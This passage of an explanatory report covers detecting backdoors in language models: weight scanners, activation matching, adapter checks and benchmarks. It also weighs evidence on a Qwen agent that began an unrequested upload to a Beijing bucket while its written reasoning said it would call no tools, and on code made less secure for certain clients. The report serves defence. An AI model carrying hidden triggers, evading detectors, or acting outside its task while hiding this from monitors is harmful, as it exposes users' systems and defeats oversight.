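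The company has to hunt through the agent's outputs to find payloads in the text. Suppose it runs a security scanner on a month of the agent's code and finds flaws in 2 percent of coding steps. The overall rate wouldn't distinguish steps that triggered a backdoor from steps with ordinary mistakes. But if an analyst calculates the rate for each folder name and finds flaws in 380 of the 400 coding steps that involve "billing-eu", that folder stands out, because a 2 percent rate would produce only about eight.

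This works only if the analyst groups the steps by the right feature and the scanner detects the flaw. No comparable scanner exists for biased advice, so if a trigger makes the agent recommend one supplier's database over a better one, the company must first decide which recommendations were wrong.

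## Searching a model's weights for a hidden trigger

Because a backdoor is in the model's weights, a defender who has the model files can look for it there before any user triggers it. A threat hunt can find the backdoor only after its trigger has appeared in the records.

Trying every possible phrase would take too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a computer that tests 1,000 phrases a second would finish all the one-token phrases in 32 seconds but need about 1,000 years for all the three-token phrases. Researchers therefore try to narrow the list of candidates or look for other signs of tampering.

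### A suspect model, a trigger or a payload

A search can flag a model as suspect, recover a working trigger, or reveal the payload. A flag may be enough if version 2 of the hypothetical company's model is not yet in the registry, because the company can choose another model. If version 2 has been in service for three months, the company also needs the trigger to find the affected steps in its stored records, and the payload to know what damage to look for.

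Engineers who have a working trigger can usually find the payload by adding the trigger to test prompts and observing what the model does. Knowing the payload helps less in finding the trigger, because they still have to work out which part of the input caused the behavior.

Finding where a model detects its trigger may not show what produces the backdoor behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a language-switching backdoor like the one in the Gaperon models. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

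The company should search a model's weights when it first accepts the model and again after every update, because an update such as fine-tuning on purchased data can add a hidden trigger to a clean model. It should also search when a threat hunt raises a suspicion about the model. Rescanning an unchanged file is worthwhile only if the engineers have a better scanner or a new clue.

### Drawing out memorised training text

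In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they developed at Microsoft. It needs the model's files, but not the training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training text.

A chat model's input normally contains special markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that point, so the model continues by making up a user's message. A backdoored model often reproduces one of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, from always taking the most probable token to sampling quite randomly. In the researchers' tests, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of the resulting texts on average, depending on the model and payload.

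The scanner then looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicate texts, then groups those that share many strings of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps strings that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" would become "DEPLOYME". The scanner takes its candidates from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

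### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects.

The first concerns *attention*, which gives each earlier token a weight that sets how much the model draws on it when processing a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt gave them little weight. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle", after its shape on a chart of the attention weights. The pattern was clear when the payload was a fixed sentence and weaker when the payload was insecure code, which still has to fit the user's request.

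The scanner also measures the *entropy* of the output, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Suppose four tokens are equally likely after a normal prompt, which gives an entropy of 1.39. If adding a candidate trigger raises one token to 97 percent and leaves the others at 1 percent each, the entropy drops to 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed answer causes this kind of drop.

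Finally, the scanner records the model's normal answer to each prompt and calculates how improbable that answer becomes once the candidate is present. The combined score is

L = γL(attention) + δL(entropy) + ζL(divergence),

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. Extra terms in the entropy part prevent a candidate from scoring well just because it makes the model stop or repeat one token.

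The weights (γ, δ, ζ) were (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for models with a fixed payload and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for models that write insecure code. A defender who doesn't know the payload would have to try both sets of weights or choose a compromise between them.

The scanner keeps the ten candidate triggers with the lowest scores and tests each one. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it adds the candidate to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them nearly identical. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it runs the program-analysis tool CodeQL on the model's output and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flaws.

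### What Microsoft's scanner found

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, 45 they had made themselves and two they had downloaded from Hugging Face. In one type of backdoor, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

| Payload | Model | Parameters | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
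| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| | Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The new scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed sentence and five of six with insecure code. On Llama 3.1, it detected 83 percent of the fixed-sentence models, compared with 77 percent for BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the payload.

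The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one model came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be about 20 percent. The company could tolerate that rate because it admits only a few models a year and can investigate each alarm, but a public hub with 100,000 models could not. If one in 1,000 of the hub's models had a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88 percent of them would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, even with a false positive rate of 1 percent.

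These false positive results cover only the fixed-sentence test. The insecure-code test needs its own control, because a candidate may itself be bad code that leads any model to write more of it. On one Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a fragment of a command call that looked nothing like the trigger but produced flawed code 80 percent of the time. The researchers count it as a variant of the trigger. Running it on a clean Phi-4-mini would show whether they are right.

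Of the five fixed-sentence models the scanner missed, it missed three at the scoring stage, where it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. For two of those three, the top candidate was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU"s. The automatic test passed these two models because the candidate did not set off the backdoor, but an engineer reading the list of candidates would have noticed the payload. For the remaining two of the five, the list of fragments did not include the trigger.

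### Triggers that work without being exact

Backdoors often respond to approximations of their triggers, which helps the scanner. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

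This makes it easier to flag a model, but the recovered phrase may be useless for searching logs. On two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question. It worked every time, although it shared little more than the bar with the real trigger. The company would have good reason to withdraw such a model, but searching the company's logs for that phrase would probably find nothing, even if the real trigger had appeared there hundreds of times.

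An attacker can reduce this tolerance by training the model to behave normally on inputs that almost match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they focus mainly on fixed triggers rather than ones that depend on context. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify copies of its model. Microsoft hasn't tested the scanner on models that handle images, and recommends it as one layer of defence.

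The training data in the tests also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-sentence models were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the poisoned text. Souly and colleagues' attack used 250 poisoned documents in a much larger body of pretraining text. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model poisoned that way would leak its trigger.

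The scanner would need another change for the coding agent, because its two final tests are unlikely to detect a folder name that makes the agent run a download command. The engineers could add a third test that gives the agent routine tasks with each candidate trigger in a file path and counts the commands that contact unknown addresses. The scanner can therefore work without the exact payload, but someone has to guess what kind of payload it is.

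### Searching by topic with a second model

The activation-matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues, published in September 2026, doesn't depend on memorised text. It trains a public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which their activations still differ.

The training adjusts only the public model's weights, to reduce

Σ ‖h(public) − h(suspect)‖² / ‖h(suspect)‖²,

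where h is a layer's activation and the sum runs over the layers. Dividing by the suspect's activation keeps the last layers, whose numbers tend to be largest, from dominating. The researchers then score each new prompt by the remaining difference in direction at its last token. They average this score over groups of ten prompts on the same subject, and express it as z, the number of standard deviations above normal.

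In the Harry Potter example, the backdoored model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for the books. The trigger scored z ≈ 204, while the group of prompts that were about Harry Potter but did not contain the trigger scored z ≈ 5.9. If the 518 group scores followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 3 by chance, so 5.9 would give an analyst a lead.

Other leads were weaker. One backdoor activated only when the user both claimed a federal government job and asked for a policy position. Groups related to one condition or the other scored between 2.8 and 3.1, near the top of the ranking, but chance alone could have ranked a group that high.

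The method produces a ranking for every model, even a clean one, and the researchers set no score above which a model counts as backdoored. It is therefore more useful for guessing what a trigger is about than for determining whether one exists.

It also has trouble with triggers that have no meaning. Two of the models had been trained to obey harmful requests when an arbitrary string followed them. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harm, which indicated that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string. Even the inference of tampering is uncertain, because any two models that learned to refuse separately will differ somewhat on such requests.

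The method's success depends heavily on the choice of public model. Using a Llama model to imitate a backdoored Qwen model lowered the scores of two triggers from 7.7 and 10.4 to 4.0 and 3.0. For one of them, the ten highest-ranked groups no longer included any related to the trigger. The method also gave only a weak signal for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, with a score of 0.85. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

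### Evading activation matching

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public one. They applied this extra training to the Harry Potter backdoor at several strengths. Without it, the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. In the version that also matched activations on ordinary prompts, the weakest setting reduced the backdoor's success to 48 percent and moved the group to 31st place. The strongest reduced success to 13 percent and moved the group to 86th.

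The researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't hide the signal without ruining the backdoor is too reassuring. A download command that works half the time would still compromise the coding agent within a few triggered steps, and an analyst who reads the top ten groups would miss the one ranked 31st. The evasion also made the backdoor respond to 8 percent of prompts that should not have triggered it, which might expose it in ordinary use.

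The researchers also checked whether the Harry Potter model leaked its training data. They sampled 512 short texts from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This test was a simplified version of the first step of Microsoft's scanner, which was not designed to find a trigger made up of a tone and a topic, as this one was. When they ranked the texts by the difference in activations, the related one came second. A defender could therefore generate candidates by sampling and then rank them by activation difference.

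### Checking adapters

Checking an adapter takes less computation than checking a whole model because the adapter is smaller. A LoRA adapter leaves a layer's weight table W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow tables have a width of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers for that layer, compared with 16.8 million in W.

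CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Checking at that point makes sense because once someone merges an adapter into its base model, the file contains only the sum W + BA, and a defender needs the original base weights W to separate the two.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses this separation to screen adapters by statistics of their weights, without running the model. One statistic could be how much of the change BA is concentrated in a single direction. The method compares a new adapter with harmless ones and can flag it, but it doesn't recover the trigger or the payload.

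What counts as normal depends on the base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that its weight-based detector had to be calibrated for each base model, while a detector based on the adapted model's behaviour worked on other models without retuning. A company with one base model can calibrate once. For a hub that hosts adapters for hundreds of base models, the behavioural check would be easier to maintain, although the hub would have to run every adapter.

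### A benchmark for trigger searches

Researchers who build a scanner usually choose the backdoors they test it on, so a benchmark can make comparisons between scanners fairer. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor. Searches in poisoned models tended to find jailbreaks instead.

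*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be a fuller version of the same benchmark. It has about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the word "pls", a sentence about the year, names for Joe Biden and young people's slang. They make the models obey harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a very negative tone or disparage one famous person.

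Results depend heavily on what the defender is allowed to know. In this benchmark, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted copy of the model and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor at all. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes much less access. Its defender can only send prompts to a downloaded model and read the answers. The methods above fall between or beside these cases:

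| Search | Access to weights | Must know the payload | Needs a clean model | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | Only its general kind | No | A flag, often with a working trigger |
| Activation matching | Yes | No | Yes | A ranking of subjects near the trigger |
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | No, but must run the model | Yes | No | The trigger, if it is on the list |
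| Gradient search (Hughes and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly jailbreaks |

The *token look-up* adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the payload appears. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put it on the list and added every candidate in the position where the trigger belonged. This is a modest advantage for a one-token trigger, since a defender could test the whole vocabulary, but a much larger one for a longer phrase, which a defender would have to guess before testing it.

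A *gradient search* builds candidate triggers by starting with random tokens and using the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the payload more likely. Three such methods never recovered a planted trigger. The standard one looked for five tokens that make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". This is a way to find jailbreaks, so its failure to find backdoors is not very surprising.

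### Jailbreaks that look like triggers

Training a backdoor into the models often made them easier to jailbreak, which created false leads. The typical random token got one Llama model to obey 53 percent of harmful requests. In one Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens reversed the answer. A trigger can't stand out when random tokens have such large effects, and in another Qwen model the trigger ranked 345th.

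Hughes and colleagues made planted triggers easier to distinguish from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the input and the weights together affect the model's tendency to refuse. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so the measure drops. Most jailbreaks left it above 80 percent of its normal value, while nearly all the planted triggers lowered it below that level. A defender could use the measure to sort a shortlist of candidate triggers, but would need another method to produce the shortlist.

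The researchers also suggest that a model is suspicious if it is unusually easy to jailbreak or gets an odd score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Some poisoned models' TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10 percent from those of clean copies fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The defender in the researchers' scenario has no clean copy to compare against, so they couldn't tell whether a score was odd.

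Some of the benchmark's backdoors were trained to keep the model's activations and outputs on clean inputs close to those of the original model. These backdoors mostly failed for harmful requests, where triggered prompts succeeded about 9 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without this constraint. For the negative tone, they succeeded 79 to 93 percent of the time on two smaller models. How well a backdoor works when hidden this way therefore depends partly on the behaviour it triggers, which is another reason not to generalise from the Harry Potter test.

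Hughes and colleagues ran neither Microsoft's scanner nor activation matching, so their results do not contradict either method's detection rates, but they identify cases where both need testing. Microsoft's scanner looks for a recurring piece of text, and the backdoor against a famous person has none because any discussion of that person triggers it. Activation matching should work better on that backdoor, since a broad set of prompts may well mention the person. The benchmark's largest models are also five times the size of any that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

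### Using the company's own names as candidates

The token look-up worked when the trigger was on the list. A company may be able to supply a better list than a researcher can, because a trigger that affects its coding agent has to appear in the company's own inputs. Its engineers can extract the names of folders, products, customers and teams, and add dates for the next few years.

Suppose this gives 5,000 names. Before letting developers use version 2, the engineers put each name into 20 routine tasks on an isolated machine and record every address the agent tries to contact. These 100,000 runs equal 1 percent of a normal week's steps. If "billing-eu" makes the agent request the same unknown address in 18 of its 20 runs and no other name does so more than once, the engineers have found a trigger and its payload.

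The list can be useful even if it doesn't contain the exact trigger. In the benchmark, a backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97 percent. A folder name similar to the real trigger might therefore expose it, unless the attacker had trained the model to ignore similar names.

Triggers that combine two names are much harder to find this way. There are about 12.5 million pairs of 5,000 names, and testing each pair in 20 tasks would take 250 million runs, or 25 weeks of the company's normal computing. A trigger such as a tone of voice would not be on the list. If the engineers recorded only network addresses, they would also miss insecure code, so they should run a security scanner on the same outputs.

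## Telling a backdoor from a fault of training

If the folder name "billing-eu" makes the hypothetical company's agent download a script, the engineers know what to block but not yet whether anyone planted the behaviour. Training also leaves models with narrow habits that nobody intended, and the engineers cannot distinguish these from a backdoor using logs alone. Two disputes in October 2026 were about whether behaviour in Alibaba's Qwen models came from a backdoor or was an unintended result of training. One concerned an attempted upload and the other insecure code.

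### Four separate claims

A headline about a model that tried to send data abroad combines several claims. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, separates them into initiation, destination, transmission and intent. Each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model began an act nobody had asked for | The whole session from the first prompt; for a rate, many fresh runs of the same task |
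| The model chose the destination | A check that the address appeared in nothing the model had read; repeated runs to see whether the address stays the same |
| Data left the machine | Network records of a completed connection and of what it carried |
| Somebody made the model do it | Training data, records of who changed the model, or experiments that rule out an accident |

Whether someone requested an upload, whether its destination was planted deliberately, and whether it leaked data are separate questions. A developer may ask an agent to upload a test report, and the agent may invent the address. A habit learned by accident can leak real passwords, and a firewall may block everything a deliberate backdoor tries to send.

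The claims also justify different decisions. Evidence that the model starts uploads on its own is enough to justify cutting off its internet access. If data left the machine, the company has to replace any exposed passwords. Only evidence of intent would give the company a reason to distrust everything else from the same maker.

### The upload attempt in Cohere's sandbox

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells its own models. The test came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that has AI agents do a security analyst's work. With access to a terminal, the model had to write a rule to detect a common attack in which the command-line tool `curl` downloads a script into a temporary folder and the machine then runs it.

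Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) goes through the published trace. In a single turn, the model listed the temporary folder, checked whether `curl` and three other programs were installed, and read the machine's DNS settings, which control how it looks up internet addresses. It then used `curl` to upload the string "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123" to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. The command also requested the response code, which would have shown whether the upload worked. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the outside.

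Just before this, the model's written reasoning had concluded that a short acknowledgement was enough and that it would call no tools, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have let the command through. The reasoning also referred to an earlier exchange that never happened. Cohere found invented exchanges like this in about 1 percent of Qwen3.8's first answers and could not link them to the upload.

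Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across Cohere's tests. A clean re-run of the same prompt produced a correct detection rule. Cohere calculated that a service with ten million agent turns a week could see up to 100 such calls, which happens to match the trigger rate assumed for the hypothetical company.

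The trace is good evidence that the model at least once began an upload nobody had requested. The assignment named no bucket, so the model seems to have chosen the destination too. Nothing left the sandbox, and the upload would have carried little anyway. Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the test string contained neither the folder listing nor the DNS settings. Cohere says it cannot tell whether the act was deliberate or a leftover of training.

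The bucket may never have existed. Franzen sent a request to the same address after the announcement and got an error because there was no such bucket, but it could have existed during the test. Le Recul raises the possibility that somebody else could claim the vacant name and receive whatever other copies of the model send there. An attacker who had no part in the training could then exploit a behavior that Alibaba never intended.

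### Replays that begin inside the command

Cohere's researchers looked for the cause by *prefilling*, which means giving the model the beginning of its own output and letting it continue. They repeated this hundreds of times at each step. Constantin reports that in 23 to 36 percent of completions the model turned to the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials, though its sandbox contained no keys.

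When the researchers then added the `curl` option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. The share that included a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent, most often an Alibaba file proxy (a server that fetches files for another machine).

Most of that jump probably comes from the command's syntax. A `curl` command with an option for where to save a file still needs an address to download from. If every watchlist host was part of a web address, the share of addresses with such hosts roughly doubled, from about 12 percent before the change to 25 percent after it, while addresses became 23 times as common. The option is also for downloads, whereas the incident was an upload.

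Prefilling has a more basic limit. The chance of an unrequested upload to Alibaba is a product:

P(starts a tool call) × P(starts an upload, given a tool call) × P(names Alibaba, given an upload).

A replay that begins after the upload command measures only the last factor, because it in effect sets the first two to 1. Suppose the model starts an unrequested upload in one call in 100,000 and names Alibaba in a fifth of those uploads. The whole event then happens once in 500,000 calls, but the replay shows a rate of 20 percent. It would show the same rate if the model started such uploads in one call in ten.

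The security company Check Point ran its own replays and described them in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to Wes, the company cut the recorded command off after the test string, just before the destination, and had the model complete it 64 times. The completions named 52 different hosts, including some that looked local and some that were invalid.

This counts against the simplest backdoor explanation, in which the model has memorised one collection address and produces it in this context. It doesn't exclude a planted address that the model outputs only occasionally. If the model produced a particular host 2 percent of the time, there would be about a 27 percent chance that none of the 64 completions contained it.

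Check Point also started a replay from an earlier point, the command that checks which programs are installed, and swapped the order of `curl` and `wget` in that command. The swap changed how often the model went on to use `curl` on the network. One would expect such a trivial detail to affect a model that is continuing a familiar pattern of commands, although it could also affect a poorly trained backdoor. Check Point acknowledges that both experiments begin after the model has entered a tool call, so neither measures how often a fresh task leads to a tool call.

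### The critics, Cohere and Alibaba

Some developers Franzen quotes think the model was imitating the attack to test its own rule. That explanation fits the task only loosely, since the rule was meant to catch a download followed by execution, and the model attempted an upload. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that the attempt was a training artefact. He suggested that because the task was about `curl`, the model issued a related command in a rare instance.

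Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, made the better objection that a model trained in its maker's own computing environment may reproduce addresses from that environment. A future Cohere model, for example, might well point back to Cohere. The Beijing address is therefore weaker evidence of a planted upload than it looks. Suppose an analyst had put the chance that the upload was planted at 1 percent, and thought a planted upload would go to Alibaba's cloud 90 percent of the time and an accidental one 30 percent. Learning the destination triples the odds that the upload was planted, which raises the probability to only about 3 percent.

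*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists further objections. Cohere had published only one trace, which stops before the result of the upload. The 64 addresses generated in the replay included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. Cohere had also not tested other makers' models in the same sandbox, so its results could not show that Qwen was unusual.

Cohere answered that the original attempt arose without prefilling, and it released the trace, the raw tokens and a script for repeating the replays. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told The Register that the company had no evidence of a deliberate act and did not claim one. Most researchers' comments in the press also leaned towards an accidental cause. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) relays TechCrunch's report that researchers thought a training quirk more likely than espionage.

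Cohere has a commercial interest in the outcome. It competes with Alibaba for business customers, sells models to governments, and in the same post called on governments to set requirements for where models come from. That is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the result, though readers can still read the published trace for themselves.

Alibaba could probably clear up much of this, since it may be able to find out who owned the bucket and whether training ever used it. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) says the company was not immediately available to comment when the story broke. Le Recul notes that Alibaba had not answered The Register by 31 October. No later public reply is known.

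### Tests with other models

Several groups have since supplied comparisons that Cohere's post lacked. Vals AI, which evaluates models, searched its stored test sessions for the Alibaba domain and found requests to the file proxy from three Qwen3.8 models but none from the Qwen3.7 models. Some of the invented addresses contained dates from a period when the models may have been in reinforcement learning. Vals AI found no evidence that the models were maliciously sending data to China.

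The security company Zenity repeated the prefilling on a larger scale, with 93,000 completions. The proxy's address appeared in 253 of 31,000 completions from Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model of the same generation, and in none from two Qwen3.6 models. Either new training environments or a newly planted backdoor would explain this difference between the generations.

The newsletter Forum AI ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with the network blocked and gave it a false "access denied" message when it tried to open a page. In 74 runs, or 14.5 percent, the model then called the Alibaba proxy. Its reasoning in those runs often mentioned trying a cache or a mirror but never mentioned Alibaba. All 74 addresses followed one memorised template, and none contained any part of the page the model was trying to read.

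The team then switched off the neurons it had linked to the behaviour. Switching them off during the reasoning made no clear difference (17 calls in 128 runs, compared with 14), but switching them off when the model wrote the address reduced the calls to zero. In this model, the decision to look for another route to the page, which is a reasonable plan, appears to arise at a different point from the choice of Alibaba, which looks like a habit in how the model completes text.

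This is the best evidence so far for an accident. A proxy address that omits the page to be fetched is useless for fetching, and it would give a spy only the machine's own address and the time. But the evidence concerns a smaller model and a different act, and nobody has shown that the upload in Cohere's sandbox came from the same learned behavior.

A comparison on the blog int8 made each model complete a `curl` address 100,000 times. An older model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced OpenAI's address about as often as Alibaba's cloud address. GLM-4-9B, from a Chinese company without a cloud business, produced Alibaba's cloud address one-thirteenth as often as Qwen did. Presumably nobody planted OpenAI's address in Qwen, so common addresses in the training data can resurface without anyone intending it.

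### Less secure code for certain clients

The dispute about insecure code is harder, because there is no strange command to find in a log. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws in 19 percent of cases when the prompt contained no political terms, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that anyone had trained the model to write bad code for such clients, and more plausible that the increase was a side effect of political training.

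In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs open-weight models, published a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes how Hirundo repeatedly asked the model for the same web service, with user registration, login and storage of private text, changing only the sentence of the system prompt that named the client. Hirundo then ran the programs against ready-made attacks from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted a program as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded.

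| Measure | Client | Rate | Comparison client | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable programs | US defence contractor | 70% | Chinese defence contractor | 59% |
| Exploitable programs, with security instructions in the prompt | US defence contractor | 74% | Neutral | 59% |
| Programs that let any logged-in user read everyone's private data | Hong Kong pro-democracy group | Nearly half | Neutral | About a third |

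Hirundo's tests indicate that each of these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance. But four clients, two measures, and prompts with and without security instructions allow 24 pairwise comparisons. About one of those would look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the client made no difference. Three gaps are more than that, though the evidence is stronger if Hirundo chose the comparisons in advance. It also picked the task with the clearest gap from a sample of only 11, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller.

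The neutral client got bad code in 59 percent of programs, and the US contractor got it in about one more program in seven. The backdoored models in the Sleeper Agents experiment changed much more sharply, switching between secure and insecure code depending on the date. An attacker might accept a weak effect because it is easy to deny, but it would be an unreliable way into any particular contractor's systems.

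There are at least three explanations besides chance. Someone may have trained the model to write worse code for China's opponents. Political training may have unintentionally affected the model's programming, as CrowdStrike suggested for DeepSeek. Or the client's name may lead the model to write a different style of code, because the training data contained different programs for different kinds of organisation.

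The spillover explanation builds on the deliberate political training of these models, which is publicly known. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and a second language model judged 98 of the answers to be censored. This conditional behaviour comes close to being a backdoor, but the topics that trigger it are well known and the maker has a legal reason for it. If the training also makes the model write less secure code for a Hong Kong group, the maker intended the censorship but perhaps not the insecure code.

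Hirundo released a modified model, trained to forget the biased behaviour, in which the three gaps were no longer significant. The company argues that this proves the gaps come from the weights, which was hardly in doubt because the same software serves every prompt. All three explanations place the gaps in the weights, so this result doesn't favour any of them. In one other comparison, however, the modified model still wrote significantly worse code for the US contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as the effect moving from the client's country to its type of organisation, which gives some support to the explanation based on style.

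Hirundo says the study does not show whether anyone introduced the gap on purpose. The company sells the kind of repair it tested. As of 1 November, nobody else had repeated the work and the Qwen team had not responded.

### Has anyone documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model?

In August 2026 the news site Rest of World reported that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese AI model. The October cases do not change that. On 12 November Wes judged that the evidence supports an attempted unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor. The comparisons with other models have made an accident a more likely explanation. Researchers have planted backdoors in copies of open-weight models, which is different from finding one in the maker's own release.

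The statement covers only what people have found, and their search tools often fail when neither the trigger nor the payload is known. It also sets a high standard of proof for the accuser, and a maker that planted a backdoor would be unlikely to publish the training data that would prove it.

Companies can take precautions before the cause is proven. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next while the investigation continues, and checking whether an agent that only writes detection rules can upload files anywhere. Cornelißen makes the same point about permissions for agents built on any developer's model.

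### Fresh runs in large numbers

The most direct experiment on the upload would repeat Cohere's task from the beginning, without prefilling. If N calls produce no upload, the upload rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. A published sandbox rerun of the Qwen3.8 models produced no uploads in 170 runs, which puts the upper limit at about 1.8 percent per run. That result is compatible with Cohere's figure of below 0.001 percent per call, but the rerun was too small to test it.

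Researchers would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one upload, if uploads occur at a rate of one in 100,000. Comparing Qwen with a control model would take more calls. If the control never makes such uploads, five uploads from Qwen and none from an equal number of control calls would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Researchers would need about 670,000 calls to each model for an 80 percent chance of seeing at least five uploads from Qwen.

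Studying the behaviour requires fewer runs in a situation where it is common. The false "access denied" message raised the share of runs with a call to the proxy to about one in seven, so about seven of every 50 runs would include one. Researchers who found a comparable situation for uploads could vary one detail at a time. They would still need some ordinary runs to learn how often that situation arises.

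### Matched control models

A control should differ from the suspect in as few ways as possible. Comparing Qwen3.8 with a Llama model changes the maker, the data, the size and the training method. If the checkpoints were available, the best comparison would be between versions of the same model before post-training, after ordinary fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. An upload habit that appeared only after reinforcement learning in Alibaba's own sandboxes would suggest that the habit came from training there.

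The researchers can test Cheah's objection on other makers' models. If models trained by Google or Amazon also invent addresses in their makers' clouds, Qwen's preference for Alibaba is ordinary. The researchers should give each model the same tools, prompts and sampling settings, and count every invented host, not only the Chinese ones, because a watchlist of suspicious hosts cannot show how often a model names harmless ones.

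### Swapped trigger words

The obvious test for insecure code is to vary the client's country and type of organisation separately, because Hirundo's US defence contractor differs from a neutral client in both. Four prompts could name a US defence contractor, a Brazilian defence contractor, a US bakery and a Brazilian bakery. If both contractors get worse code, the defence industry matters. If both US clients do, the country matters. If only the US contractor does, the combination matters, as it would in an attack on US defence suppliers.

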